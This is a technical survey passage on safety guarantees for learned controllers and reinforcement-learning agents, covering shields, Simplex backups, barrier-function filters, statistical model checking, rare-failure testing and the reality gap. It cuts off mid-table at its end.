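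Suppose a robot moves along a row of four squares. Squares 1 and 2 are dry, square 3 is wet and square 4 is a pit. The robot can stay or move one square left or right, but on the wet square it may slide right whatever it does. The program removes square 4, then removes square 3 because every action on it might end in the pit. Square 2 remains because the robot can avoid the removed squares by staying or moving left. The winning region is squares 1 and 2. If the robot tries to move right from square 2, the shield blocks the move, two steps before the robot could be in the pit. A rule that only blocked moves into the pit would let the robot onto square 3, where it has no safe action.

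The game for the water tank has 602 states. Its shield prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres and the model allows at most 99. The program computed this shield in less than a second.

A shield can give the agent a list of permitted actions to choose from, or it can wait for the agent's choice and replace it if necessary. Replacement works with any finished policy. In a simulated driving task, Alshiekh and colleagues found that an unshielded agent was still crashing at the end of training, while a shielded one never crashed and learned faster. They warn that the shield has to stay on after training, because even an agent penalised for each blocked action may choose such actions later.

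Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, show that a policy trained with a safety filter can do badly without it. They trained pendulum controllers while a filter replaced each dangerous action with a safe one, and the training algorithm learned only from the replacements. When they tested these controllers without the filter from 1,000 starting states, every run ended in a dangerous action, after about 15 steps on average. Other controllers learned from their own dangerous actions, with a large penalty for each, and completed all 1,000 runs of 500 steps.

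### A trusted backup

The Simplex architecture, an older idea from control engineering, suits continuous states and actions. It consists of an untrusted controller, a simple backup controller that engineers have proved safe, and a switch between them. The proof applies only within a recoverable region, a set of states from which the backup keeps the system safe indefinitely. Before each action, the switch predicts the next state and activates the backup if that state lies outside the region.

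Phan and colleagues use this on a simulated rover that drives to a target between obstacles. The backup brakes to a stop and then looks for a safe direction. With speed v, maximum braking a and distance l to the nearest obstacle the sensors detect, a state is recoverable if

l ≥ 0.2 + v²/(2a) + 0.01

The first term is the required clearance in metres, the second is the braking distance, and the last allows for obstacles that stick out between two sensors. At its top speed of 0.8 metres per second, braking at 1.6 metres per second squared, the rover needs 0.41 metres. The network gets control back only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away, which prevents rapid switching.

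The backup took over in 456 of 10,000 runs. While the backup was in control, the program kept training the network on what the network would have done. Before this extra training, the network on its own reached the target from 865 of 1,000 starting states and would have triggered the backup from 100. Afterwards, it reached the target from 970 and would still have triggered the backup from 8.

The same architecture works for evolved agents. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, put it on a physical pendulum mounted on a rotating arm. They evolved a network with 769 weights using CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that also adapts the shape of its random disturbances. The backup is a standard linear controller, and its recoverable region is approximated by the states x with

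xᵀPx < 1

where x lists the two angles and two angular velocities, and P is a fixed matrix of weights. The switch computes this number every two milliseconds. When it reaches 1, the backup takes over, and when it falls below 0.1, the network resumes. After a strong push, the network drove the pendulum towards a fall and the backup recovered it. The switch also checks that the network's answers arrive on time, which matters because the slowest of 10,000 control cycles took 3.98 milliseconds out of an allowed 4.

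However, this system doesn't quite have a guarantee, because the switch checks the current state instead of the predicted one. A single bad action could in principle take the pendulum beyond recovery before the backup starts. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge this, but they left out the prediction because computing time was short, their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious, and the problem never came up in their experiments. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a remedy that needs less computation: shrink the region by the furthest the state can move in one time step, and switch at the smaller boundary.

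A cautious region makes the backup take over in states where the network would have been fine. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, reduce these unnecessary takeovers for mobile robots by using several backups and computing the region for the current conditions. Their system stayed safe when they deliberately introduced faults.

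### Changing the action as little as possible

Simplex replaces the network's action entirely. A barrier-function filter instead looks for the closest safe action. Let u₀ be the network's action, f(x, u) the state that follows x under action u, and B a barrier function, which is at most zero in the safe region. At each step the filter solves

minimise |u − u₀|² over all possible actions u

subject to B(f(x, u)) ≤ (1 − γ) B(x)

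where γ is a constant between 0 and 1. If B(x) is at most zero, the condition keeps the next value at most zero too. A small γ also limits how quickly the system can approach the boundary. When the condition is linear in u, this is a quadratic program, a standard kind of problem that software can solve quickly.

Suppose a robot must stay at least half a metre from a wall and can choose its speed u towards the wall afresh every 0.1 seconds. If d is its distance from the wall, the next distance is d − 0.1u, and B = 0.5 − d is a barrier function. With γ = 0.2 the condition becomes

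u ≤ 2(d − 0.5)

At 1 metre from the wall, the limit is 1 metre a second. If the network outputs a speed of 3 metres a second, the filter reduces it to 1, and if the network outputs 0.8, the filter changes nothing. The limit falls to 0.2 metres a second at 0.6 metres from the wall, so the robot slows down gradually instead of braking suddenly.

A real robot can't change its speed instantly, so its barrier function has to include the braking distance. Otherwise the robot may reach a state where no possible action satisfies the filter's condition. Jäger and colleagues also criticise safety filters for chattering, or switching rapidly between corrections. Phan and colleagues point out that one related method, which fits a linear condition to data, has no formal guarantee because the fit may be wrong.

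### Allowing a small risk

A shield that blocks every action with any risk can make a task impossible. Suppose the robot's charger is on the wet square, where the robot has a 1% chance of sliding into the pit at each step. The shield would always block the robot from charging. Permitting any action that adds at most 1% to the risk would allow it to charge, but its chance of falling within 100 steps on the wet square would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

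*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that shields of this common type don't guarantee any limit on the total risk. In a power-management task with a limit of 1%, an agent with such a shield still reached a bad state with probability 47.9%, the same as without a shield.

They also prove that no shield can both enforce a limit on the total risk and leave every safe policy unchanged. Suppose a coin toss sends an agent into one of two rooms, each with a harmless action and a fatal one, and the limit on the probability of death is 50%. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one of the rooms is safe, because it stays within the limit, but a policy that takes it in both always kills the agent. When the agent tries to take the fatal action in the left room, the shield can't observe what it would have done in the right room. If the shield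 blocks the action, it may interfere with a safe policy. If it allows the action, it has to block the fatal action in the right room to enforce the limit, which interferes with the safe policy that takes the fatal action only there.

Heck and colleagues solve this by committing to one option in advance. Their online shield starts by permitting only the safest actions. After each episode, it checks the choices it blocked and permits one from then on if the worst policy it would then allow still meets the limit. It has to wait until the episode ends because a shield that updated during the episode could permit the fatal action in whichever room the agent entered, and the agent would then always die.

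The table gives results for agents trained to seek reward without regard to safety. The classical shield forbids all avoidable risk.

| Task | States | Risk without shield | Limit | Choices allowed, classical shield | Choices allowed, online shield | Risk, online shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor | 15 | 12.5% | 10% | 2% | 20% | 10.0% |
| Power management | 797 | 47.9% | 5% | 77% | 84% | 4.7% |
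| Drone delivery | 1,859 | 24.0% | 20% | 21% | 54% | 16.0% |
| Larger drone delivery | 87,000 | 91.2% | 20% | 16% | 73% | 19.7% |

The online shield allows far more of the agent's choices in three of the four tasks. But Heck and colleagues don't report how much reward the agents lost, and blocking a quarter of an agent's choices could remove a little of its reward or nearly all of it, depending on which choices are blocked.

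*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests how shielding affects reward in a small grid world with slippery floors and lava. Agents trained behind shields with risk thresholds of 1% and 0.1% reached high reward early, with only a few violations. An unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward but fell into the lava throughout training.

These problems are all small. The largest task in the table has fewer states than the cart-pole divided into 160,000 boxes, and Marzari and colleagues observe that shields have mostly been tried on small, discrete tasks. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) builds shields for continuous states from data. It uses some of the data to propose a larger safe set and the rest to test it, and the new set replaces the old one only if it passes. The guarantee holds with a stated probability.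 For agents that can't observe the whole state, *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) splits the problem into smaller models and computes their shields in parallel.

### Constrained reinforcement learning

Constrained reinforcement learning sounds similar to shielding, but it works only through training. Each violation has a cost, and the program looks for a policy that solves

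maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

where R is the return, C is the total cost in an episode, d is the permitted average and E is the average over chance. A common method is to maximise E[R] − λ(E[C] − d) and raise the penalty λ while the average cost is above d.

If a collision has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, and the limit d is 0.01, then a policy that crashes once in every hundred episodes satisfies the constraint. Nothing intervenes during the episode in which it crashes. Training may also fail to meet the constraint. Phan and colleagues note that *Constrained Policy Optimization*, a well-known algorithm of this kind, satisfies its constraints only approximately.

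The advantage is that the program needs only a way to count violations, not a model of the environment. The two methods also work well together, because an agent that has learned to avoid danger triggers its shield less often, as the rover did after its extra training.

### What the guarantee depends on

The shield's model has to include everything the environment can do. If the tank's inlet delivers 3 litres a second instead of 2, opening the valve at 93 litres can overflow the tank. Alshiekh and colleagues' construction counts any behaviour outside the model as a win for the agent, because the shield only has to work in environments that match the model. The guarantee therefore ends once the environment does something outside the model.

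The shield also needs correct information about the current state. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, a submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out. Alshiekh and colleagues' agent learned from screen images, but the shield read the oxygen level and depth directly from the simulator. On a real submarine, the shield would need reliable gauges. If a robot finds obstacles with a camera, the shield can't protect it from any that the vision software misses. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore extends the Simplex idea to perception, with the learned and safety components sharing information.

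A safe action must also always be available. Phan and colleagues also tested a simulated insulin pump, where the backup switches the pump off. Switching it off can't remove insulin the patient has already received, so the backup has to take over before blood sugar becomes too low to recover. The guarantee covers only low blood sugar, so a pump that stays off satisfies it even while the patient's blood sugar climbs.

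Even when all these conditions hold, the guarantee limits the agent's behaviour without making it predictable. The shielded robot stays on squares 1 and 2, but it may wait, move back and forth, or keep trying to move right. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the purpose of run-time assurance as limiting the learned controller's authority, not making the controller itself verifiable.

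A shield of this kind also can't guarantee that the agent does its job. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, give the example of an office robot that must never enter the conference room while it is occupied and must eventually visit the break room. A shield can enforce the first rule because the robot would break it at a definite step. The second rule has no such step, since a robot that hasn't visited the break room yet might still do so later. A shield could satisfy the first rule by keeping the robot in the storage room forever, so someone still has to measure how often a shielded agent completes its task.

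## Statistical guarantees from simulated and physical trials

The obvious way to estimate how often an agent succeeds is to run it many times and count the successes. This doesn't require the network's weights or the equations of motion, so the same test works for a policy of any size. The algebra that turns the count into a guarantee takes one line, but it relies on assumptions that cause most of the difficulty.

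### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a frozen policy completes n episodes without a failure. If it fails in any given episode with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is greater than some limit ε, that chance is less than (1 − ε)ⁿ. An engineer who wants policies worse than ε to pass the test with probability at most δ should therefore choose n so that (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ δ, which means

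n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε)

With ε and δ both at 1%, the right-hand side is 458.2, so n is 459. If all 459 episodes succeed, the engineer can state with 99% confidence that the policy fails in at most 1% of episodes. For the cart-pole, these episodes take about 77 minutes of simulated time, which a laptop can compute in seconds.

Raising the confidence level from 99% to 99.99% only doubles the number of episodes required, to 917. But n grows in proportion to 1/ε, so much lower failure rates require far more episodes. A limit of one failure in a billion episodes requires about 4.6 billion episodes at 99% confidence.

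A failure limit of 1% per episode still allows a 63% chance of at least one failure in 100 episodes, as with the robot charging on the wet square.

The 99% is the probability that the test rejects a policy whose failure rate is just over the 1% limit, not the probability that a policy which passed is good. If a company submits 1,000 policies that each fail in slightly more than 1% of episodes, about ten will pass even though all of them exceed the limit.

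### When some episodes fail

If k of the n episodes fail, the upper limit on the failure probability is the value of p at which the chance of k or fewer failures is δ. This is the Clopper–Pearson bound, and with k = 0 it gives the formula above.

GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) use it in *CORE-RL* to test policies that a buyer can query but not inspect. They trained one policy with each of four algorithms on each of three simulated tasks, froze all twelve, and ran each for 10,000 episodes. A policy passed if the upper limit on its failure probability, at 90% confidence, was no more than 5%. Two passed. One policy for a simulated car failed in 4.6% of its episodes but didn't pass, because its upper limit was 5.1%.

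An episode counts as a failure here if the agent doesn't finish the task or exceeds a safety budget. Both conditions matter, because an agent can finish the task and still exceed the budget. One policy for a four-legged robot with a speed limit finished the task in 98.5% of episodes but exceeded the safety budget in 99.8%.

Guarantees about average reward are much looser than guarantees about failure rates. A policy whose measured average was 26.5 had a guaranteed average of only −273.5, even after 10,000 episodes. The bound has to allow for rare episodes with an enormous negative reward, whereas each episode can add at most one to a count of failures.

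### Statistical model checking

This kind of test is called statistical model checking when the property is written in a formal language. A program simulates the system, checks each run against the property, and uses a statistical test to decide whether the runs are enough evidence that the system satisfies it (Legay and Delahaye, 2010, *Statistical Model Checking*). Legay (2011), in *Distributed Parametric and Statistical Model Checking*, calls the method a trade-off between testing and formal verification. It can handle systems far too large for a proof, but it never gives certainty.

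Published policies often do badly on such a test. In *SMC-ES*, Curcio, Mancini and Tronci (2026) tested whether 25 policies for simulated walking robots keep the robot out of unsafe states such as a fall. The policies came from a public library whose maintainers had offered them as well-trained examples. With ε and δ at 1%, only six passed.

Curcio, Mancini and Tronci then trained their own policies with an evolution strategy and repeated the check until a policy passed. Their policy for a simulated humanoid achieved a return of at least 12,240 in the runs of the final check, which is among the highest in the literature. Their theorem supports only the claim that this policy fails in at most 1% of scenarios, at the stated confidence. This is weaker than their statement that the policy guarantees the humanoid never falls, regardless of its initial state.

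### Growing a region and a policy together

*Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) extends this method and tests the results on hardware. In one of its two tasks, a cart must hold a commanded position on a short track while balancing a pole. In the other, a quadrotor with a twelve-dimensional state must fly to a point and hover there.

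The method starts from a simple linear controller and a linear approximation of the physics, for which a Lyapunov function proves stability. The proof covers an ellipsoid of starting states, the same shape as the recoverable region for Nesti and colleagues' pendulum. The program then goes through these steps:

1. It picks some representative starting states in the ellipsoid and trains a network on them with an evolution strategy, concentrating on the cases that currently go worst. Breaking a limit on position, angle or speed lowers the fitness.
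2. Once the network handles all of these cases, the program draws new starting states at random from the ellipsoid and simulates them. If a run breaks a limit or falls too far short of the promised return, it is a counterexample. The program adds the counterexamples to the training cases, trains again, and restarts the check from zero.
3. If the check finds no counterexample, the program stretches the ellipsoid along one axis and goes back to training. When it can't find a policy that passes on the larger region, it returns to the last one that did and tries another axis. It stops when no axis can grow.

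The final regions were 6.14 times as large as the certified ellipsoid for the cart-pole and 224 times as large for the quadrotor. The table gives the share of runs that broke a limit. SAC (soft actor-critic) is a widely used gradient-based algorithm, and the other three comparison algorithms are variants of it designed to be safer.

| Policy | Cart-pole, certified region | Cart-pole, enlarged region | Quadrotor, certified region | Quadrotor, enlarged region |
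|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Evolved, with noise in training | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SAC | 13.7% | 20.2% | 8.6% | 18.7% |
| SAC, Lyapunov-based reward | 2.6% | 7.2% | 5.3% | 15.0% |
| SAC, penalties for violations | 2.6% | 7.1% | 47.6% | 54.1% |
| SAC, added to the linear controller | 5.0% | 8.4% | 14.6% | 40.7% |

The four SAC policies had levelled off at similar returns during training. On the quadrotor, policies with similar scores broke the limits in 5% to 48% of runs that started in the same region.

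The factor of 224 is large mainly because it is a ratio of volumes in twelve dimensions. Stretching every axis by a factor of 1.57 multiplies the volume by about 6 in four dimensions and by about 224 in twelve, so the two results are equally good. The ratios also compare different kinds of guarantee. The Lyapunov proof covers every state in the ellipsoid for unlimited time, but only under the linear approximation. The statistical check uses the full simulator, but it covers a limited time and allows failures from up to 1% of the region.

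### Why the evolved policies had no failures

The table doesn't show that evolution produces safer agents than gradients do, because only the evolved policies were trained on cases they had failed. The evolutionary procedure also keeps training until a policy passes, so any policy it returns as verified has a zero in the table. It used far more computing too, with up to 1,000 processor cores running for about two and a half hours on the cart-pole, compared with roughly four hours on one core for each SAC policy.

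A fair comparison would give a gradient method the same counterexamples, the same chance to retry and the same computing budget. Nobody has run it, but two results suggest that gradient methods would do much better under those conditions. First, four of the six public policies that passed Curcio, Mancini and Tronci's check came from gradient-based training, without any counterexample loop. The other two came from a random-search method closely related to evolution strategies. Two of the three policies from that method passed, a better rate, but three of the 25 policies checked are too few to conclude anything. Second, Prashant and Easwaran's gradient-trained policies improved a lot after extra practice near their failures.

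The loop also has a statistical flaw. A bad policy can pass a single check by luck with probability up to δ, and *SMC-ES* uses the same δ of 1% in every round. Over 20 rounds with bad policies, the chance that at least one passes could be as high as 18%. Halving δ each round, starting at 0.5%, would keep the total below 1% however many rounds there are. The minimum for the 20th check would rise from 459 runs to 1,838, which is still little work compared with the training.

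### Scenario optimisation

The loop needs fresh runs for every check because a policy will do well on the runs used to design it. Scenario optimisation uses the same runs for both the design and the guarantee. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) reports that a substantial part of its field relies on this method.

To set a limit on how far the cart strays from the centre, an engineer can record the greatest distance in each of N independent runs and take the largest as her limit c. The next run will exceed c only if it is the largest of all N + 1 runs. Each run is equally likely to be the largest, so the average chance of this is 1/(N + 1). The zero-failure argument also applies. If future runs exceeded c with probability above ε, all N recorded runs must have stayed below a level that each had more than an ε chance of passing. With 459 runs, she has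 99% confidence that at most 1% of future runs will exceed c.

With d adjustable numbers instead of one, the reasoning is similar as long as the problem is convex, which roughly means that a mixture of two acceptable designs is also acceptable. At most d of the sampled runs then determine the answer, as *Performative Scenario Optimization* (2026) explains, and removing any other run changes nothing. *From Global to Local* (2026) gives a simple sufficient number of runs,

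N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + d)

For five numbers and 1% limits, this is about 1,920 runs.

Choosing a neural network's weights isn't a convex problem, so this method can't certify a whole policy the way it certifies c. Most uses keep the policy fixed and fit something simpler, such as a certificate of its safety. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) fits barrier functions that are weighted sums of fixed features. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) first trains a neural certificate in the ordinary way and then adjusts some of its weights by linear programming. The number of samples doesn't depend on the number of state variables, which is a great advantage over dividing the state space into cells. However, the result only limits the volume of states where the certificate's conditions fail. If they fail even in a small region,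 a barrier function no longer proves that runs stay inside the safe set. If many runs pass through that region, the failure rate can be much higher than the region's share of the volume.

Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, used the method to find where a policy needs more training. They trained agents on the cart-pole and on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, using PPO, a gradient method. They then used 1,000 runs to fit two barrier functions, one strict and one generous, and to compute lower and upper limits on the probability of a violation. Finally, they continued training from starting states that tend to lead into the area between the two barriers, where the policy's safety is uncertain.

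On the cart-pole, the lower and upper limits on the failure rate were 21% and 48% before targeted training and 10% and 15% after it. The same amount of ordinary extra training left them at 21% and 43%. For Ant, the upper limit fell from 41% to 18% with targeted training but was 45% after ordinary training. Targeted training clearly helped, but an agent that may fail in 15% of runs is far from safe, even if its average reward is 96% of the scale's maximum.

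### Sampling part of the problem

Some methods take samples only where a proof is out of reach. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, do this for controllers that steer by camera, including one for a physical miniature car. They draw starting positions at random. For each one, a verifier follows every image that a trained image generator could produce and tries to prove that the vehicle stays safe for a fixed number of steps. If the proof succeeds for a share v of N positions, the probability of safety is at least

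v − √(ln(2/δ) / 2N)

with confidence 1 − δ. With 1,000 positions, all proved safe, and δ at 1%, this gives 94.9%. The zero-failure bound would give 99.5% from the same data, since it makes use of the fact that nothing failed. Ma and colleagues' formula has the advantage that it still works when some proofs fail. Their guarantee also assumes that for every real image the generator can produce one close to it, which no finite set of photographs can establish.

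Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, apply sampling to agents with memory. They run the policy to find which memory states it reaches, then estimate how often it misbehaves in them, with a stated limit on the error. Considering only those states avoids false alarms from memory values that never occur.

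### Failures too rare to count

Three papers set out the limits of testing long before anyone applied those limits to learned agents. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered the failure rates required for airliners, around one in a billion per hour. By the zero-failure bound, showing such a rate with 99% confidence takes 4.6 billion hours of testing without a failure, which is about 525,000 years on one test rig or 525 years on a thousand running in parallel.

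Having three programs vote and following the majority can reduce failures, but the size of the reduction depends on whether the programs fail independently. If each fails once in a thousand runs and the failures are independent, two of them would fail together only about three times in a million runs. Butler and Finelli point out that independence is an assumption that needs evidence, and that separately written programs have failed on the same inputs more often than expected by chance. Independence is even harder to assume for three policies trained from different seeds in the same simulator, because they may all have learned its errors.

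Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that an observer with no strong prior belief about a system's reliability, after seeing it run for t hours without failing, should give it roughly an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. A thousand hours without failure are therefore reasonable evidence about the next thousand hours, but almost no evidence about the next billion. Anyone who believes after such a test that the system fails only once per billion hours must base most of that belief on something other than the test.

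In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars twelve and a half years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Estimating the actual death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Whenever the software changes, it is unclear whether the miles already driven still count as evidence.

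Simulators have weakened part of this argument. Testing the cart-pole for 4.6 billion episodes takes about 2.3 trillion steps, which a bank of processors computing 100 million steps a second would finish in under seven hours. A one-in-a-billion bound is therefore attainable with a simple simulator, but usually not with a detailed one. *ActivFORMS* (2019) names two techniques for such rare events, importance sampling and importance splitting.

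Importance sampling changes the probabilities in a simulation to make failures common, then weights the results to correct for the change. The robot on the walkway, for example, moves a metre away from the drop with probability ¾ and a metre towards it with probability ¼. If it starts 20 metres away, the probability that it ever falls is (1/3)²⁰, or about one in 3.5 billion, so ordinary simulation would almost never produce a fall. If the simulation swaps the two probabilities, the robot drifts towards the drop and always falls eventually. To correct for the swap, the program divides the true probability of each step by the one it used, then multiplies these ratios together. The ratio is 1/3 for each step towards the drop and 3 for each step away. A robot that falls has taken exactly 20 more steps towards the drop than away from it, so every run gives (1/3)²⁰, which is the true probability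 of a fall.

An altered simulation works perfectly only if its designer already knows how failures happen, which is never fully the case in real problems. If it makes one kind of failure common and overlooks another, the estimate will usually be too low, and the data won't reveal the error. Splitting requires less knowledge of how failures happen. The program estimates the chance of getting from 20 metres to 15, starts many new runs from there, estimates the chance of getting from 15 to 10, and so on. Each of the four stages has a probability of 1 in 243, which is easy to measure, and their product is the estimated probability of failure.

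Both techniques give the probability of failure in the simulator. When that probability is tiny, the real one can be very different even if the simulator is only slightly wrong. If the real robot moves towards the drop with probability 0.30 instead of 0.25, its chance of falling is (3/7)²⁰, or about one in 23 million, which is some 150 times higher than in the simulator.

### What the count assumes

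The bound applies only if the episodes are independent draws. If a walking robot completes 459 episodes on the same randomly generated terrain, they are good evidence about that terrain but count as a single trial for terrains in general. Physical tests have this problem more often than simulated ones, because a team that does all its runs in one afternoon uses the same battery, floor and motors.

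The engineer must also fix the policy before drawing the test episodes and leave it unchanged during testing. *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026) states this condition in its proof. An engineer who sees a failure, adjusts the network and counts the earlier successes towards the total has no guarantee. Testing many versions and keeping one that passes also weakens the guarantee, for the same reason as the repeated rounds above. GS and colleagues test each policy under many noise settings and correct for this by requiring more confidence in each.

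The assumption that fails most often is that test episodes resemble those the agent meets in use. In tests by GS and colleagues, a PPO policy for the simulated car finished its task in all 10,000 noise-free episodes but exceeded the safety budget in 19.5% of them. With 5% random noise on its observations, it failed in 74.5% of episodes, mostly because it no longer finished the task. No number of noise-free episodes would have revealed this sensitivity. Noise of the same size on its actions made almost no difference.

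An agent can also change the conditions in which it is used. Once pedestrians learn that a driverless car always stops for them, more of them may step into the road, and tests based on their earlier behaviour would no longer apply. *Performative Scenario Optimization* deals with distributions that shift in response to the decision.

### The reality gap

For a policy trained and tested in simulation, the difference between the test and the use includes everything the simulator gets wrong. Roboticists call this the reality gap. Let D be the largest difference between the probabilities that the simulator and the real world give to any event. Then

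P(failure in reality) ≤ P(failure in simulation) + D

More simulated runs tighten the limit on the first term and reveal nothing about D.

The term "reality gap" comes from evolutionary robotics. In *Noise and the Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995) evolved networks in simulation for a small wheeled robot that had to avoid obstacles or seek a light, then ran them on the real robot. The networks transferred best when the simulator had about as much noise as the robot. Without noise, evolution could exploit details that repeated exactly only in the simulator. With twice the real noise, networks could come to depend on the noise.

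Jakobi argued more generally in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (1997) that a simulator needs to be accurate only about the few features that the behaviour depends on. The designer should vary everything else so much from trial to trial that any network relying on it fails and dies out. Engineers who train with gradients now do much the same by varying masses, friction and disturbances, which they call domain randomisation. Too much variation can make the policy worse, because some of the random worlds it trains on may be impossible to handle.

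Curcio, Cao and Caccamo tested their policies on a physical cart-pole and a physical quadrotor. The cart started 0.10, 0.20 or 0.28 metres from its target, with and without a powerful fan blowing on it. The policy evolved with noise settled the cart within two seconds every time. The policy evolved without noise took 14 to 20 seconds, as did the certified linear controller in most cases. On the quadrotor, the policy evolved with noise followed its course most accurately, and the linear controller failed when the fan was on.

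Their most informative result about the gap comes from policies trained in the first stage of the procedure, before the region had grown. These policies had passed the statistical check on the certified region, but the cart-pole policy evolved without noise failed to stabilise the system. Neither quadrotor policy completed its course in a second, more detailed simulator, and one crashed, so the certificate from one simulator did not hold even in another simulator. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo conclude that a large verified region is essential for transfer. It may well help, but the later policies had also trained for longer and on more counterexamples, and the experiment doesn't separate these causes.

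The physical tests were good demonstrations, but there were too few for a guarantee. If each of the six cart-pole settings counts as one independent success, the failure probability can only be bounded below 54% with 99% confidence. Lowering this bound to 1% would take 459 physical runs without a failure, or about two and a half hours at 20 seconds each. That is feasible for a cart on a rail but much harder for a quadrotor, since a failed run may destroy the aircraft, and a repaired or replaced aircraft isn't quite the same system that completed the earlier runs.

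## Experiments that repeat the training or change the environment

A count of successful episodes applies to one frozen policy in one kind of environment, so an engineer who retrains the policy with a new seed, or uses it somewhere new, has to count again. Researchers have measured the effects of these changes by training the same kind of agent many times, and by testing trained agents in environments that differ from the training environment in a known way.

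### What an average leaves out

Suppose the engineer trains ten cart-pole policies with ten seeds, runs each for 100 episodes, and finds that the pole stays up in 900 of the 1,000 episodes. One policy may account for all the failures, in which case she can use any of the other nine. But every policy may instead have failed in 10 of its 100 episodes, and then there is no good policy to choose.

A standard formula separates these cases. Let R be the result of a random episode with a randomly chosen policy, m that policy's own average, and v the variance between its episodes. Then

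Var(R) = Var(m) + E[v]

The first term on the right is the spread across seeds, and the second is the average spread across episodes. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the total is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 in both cases. All of it comes from the first term when there is one bad policy, and from the second when all ten policies are equally unreliable.

The average and variance of a policy's score don't reveal its worst case. A fall from one starting state in a million hardly affects either, so ten policies can get a perfect score in every test episode and still all fail from some starting state.

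Researchers tend to look at only one of these quantities. *Let's Play Again* (2019) points out that people who train Atari-playing agents with several seeds, to allow for chance in training, may still neglect how much a single trained agent's performance varies from game to game.

### The same program with different seeds

*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) contains the best-known demonstration of seed variation. Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged runner called HalfCheetah ten times with TRPO, a gradient method, changing only the seed. When they averaged the runs in two groups of five, the learning curves looked as if they came from two different algorithms. A t-test, which checks whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain, gave p = 0.0016 averaged over the course of training. Chance alone should produce a difference that large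 about once in 600 comparisons.

There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, though, and if the runs vary a lot, some of these splits will show a big difference. The experiment shows that an average of five runs can mislead, but not how often it does. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) notes that every deep reinforcement learning paper Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five runs or fewer, and that some papers reported only the average of their best runs.

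The choice of code also mattered. Henderson and colleagues compared three implementations of TRPO on HalfCheetah, using networks of the same size, and got average returns of 1,939, 834 and 205. The algorithm used to train a policy is therefore a poor guide to how well the policy performs.

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, measured how unreliable results are when they come from only a few training runs. They trained five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games, with two to three hours of play per game. Most published results on this benchmark came from three or five runs, so they repeatedly drew small samples from their 100 runs and calculated the median score over the games, as a researcher reporting results would have done. They found that it takes 50 to 100 runs to estimate this median reliably. Even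 when they compared two sets of 100 runs of the same algorithm, one set could score 20% higher than the other.

Some of the apparent progress on this benchmark also came from a change in scoring. Researchers usually report an agent's score at the end of training, but the reported scores for an algorithm called CURL were the maximum over several evaluations. When Agarwal and colleagues scored a rival algorithm, DER, the same way, it did far better than CURL, although CURL's published median was higher.

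They recommend summarising results with the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of the scores and averages the rest. This is sensible for comparing algorithms, because a few unusual runs no longer determine which one ranks first. It is a bad summary for anyone worried about failure, because if training fails completely in 20% of runs on a task, the interquartile mean for that task excludes all of them.

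### What the spread looks like in 2026

Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran each algorithm 100 times on each task to measure how much performance varied between runs. On a task in which the agent has to swing a pendulum upright, 30% of PPO's runs failed.

The usual error bars can miss failures like these. Suppose 70 runs score 800 and 30 score 0. The average is 560, with a standard error of 37. The standard error measures uncertainty about the average, not the difference between runs, so with 10,000 runs it would shrink to less than 4 even though 30% of the runs would still fail. The standard deviation doesn't shrink in this way, but the range within one standard deviation of the average is 193 to 927, which excludes all the failed runs.

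Tanaka and Mahmood instead measure the gap between the 5th and 95th percentile runs as a share of the range of possible scores. The table gives their results for 48 simulated control tasks, from the last 100,000 steps of training. TD-MPC and its successor TD-MPC2 learn a model of the environment and use it to plan. Scores are percentages of the maximum. The last column averages only the 21 tasks on which every algorithm's near-best run had learned something, so it isn't the difference between the other columns.

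| Algorithm | 5th percentile run | Median run | 95th percentile run | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
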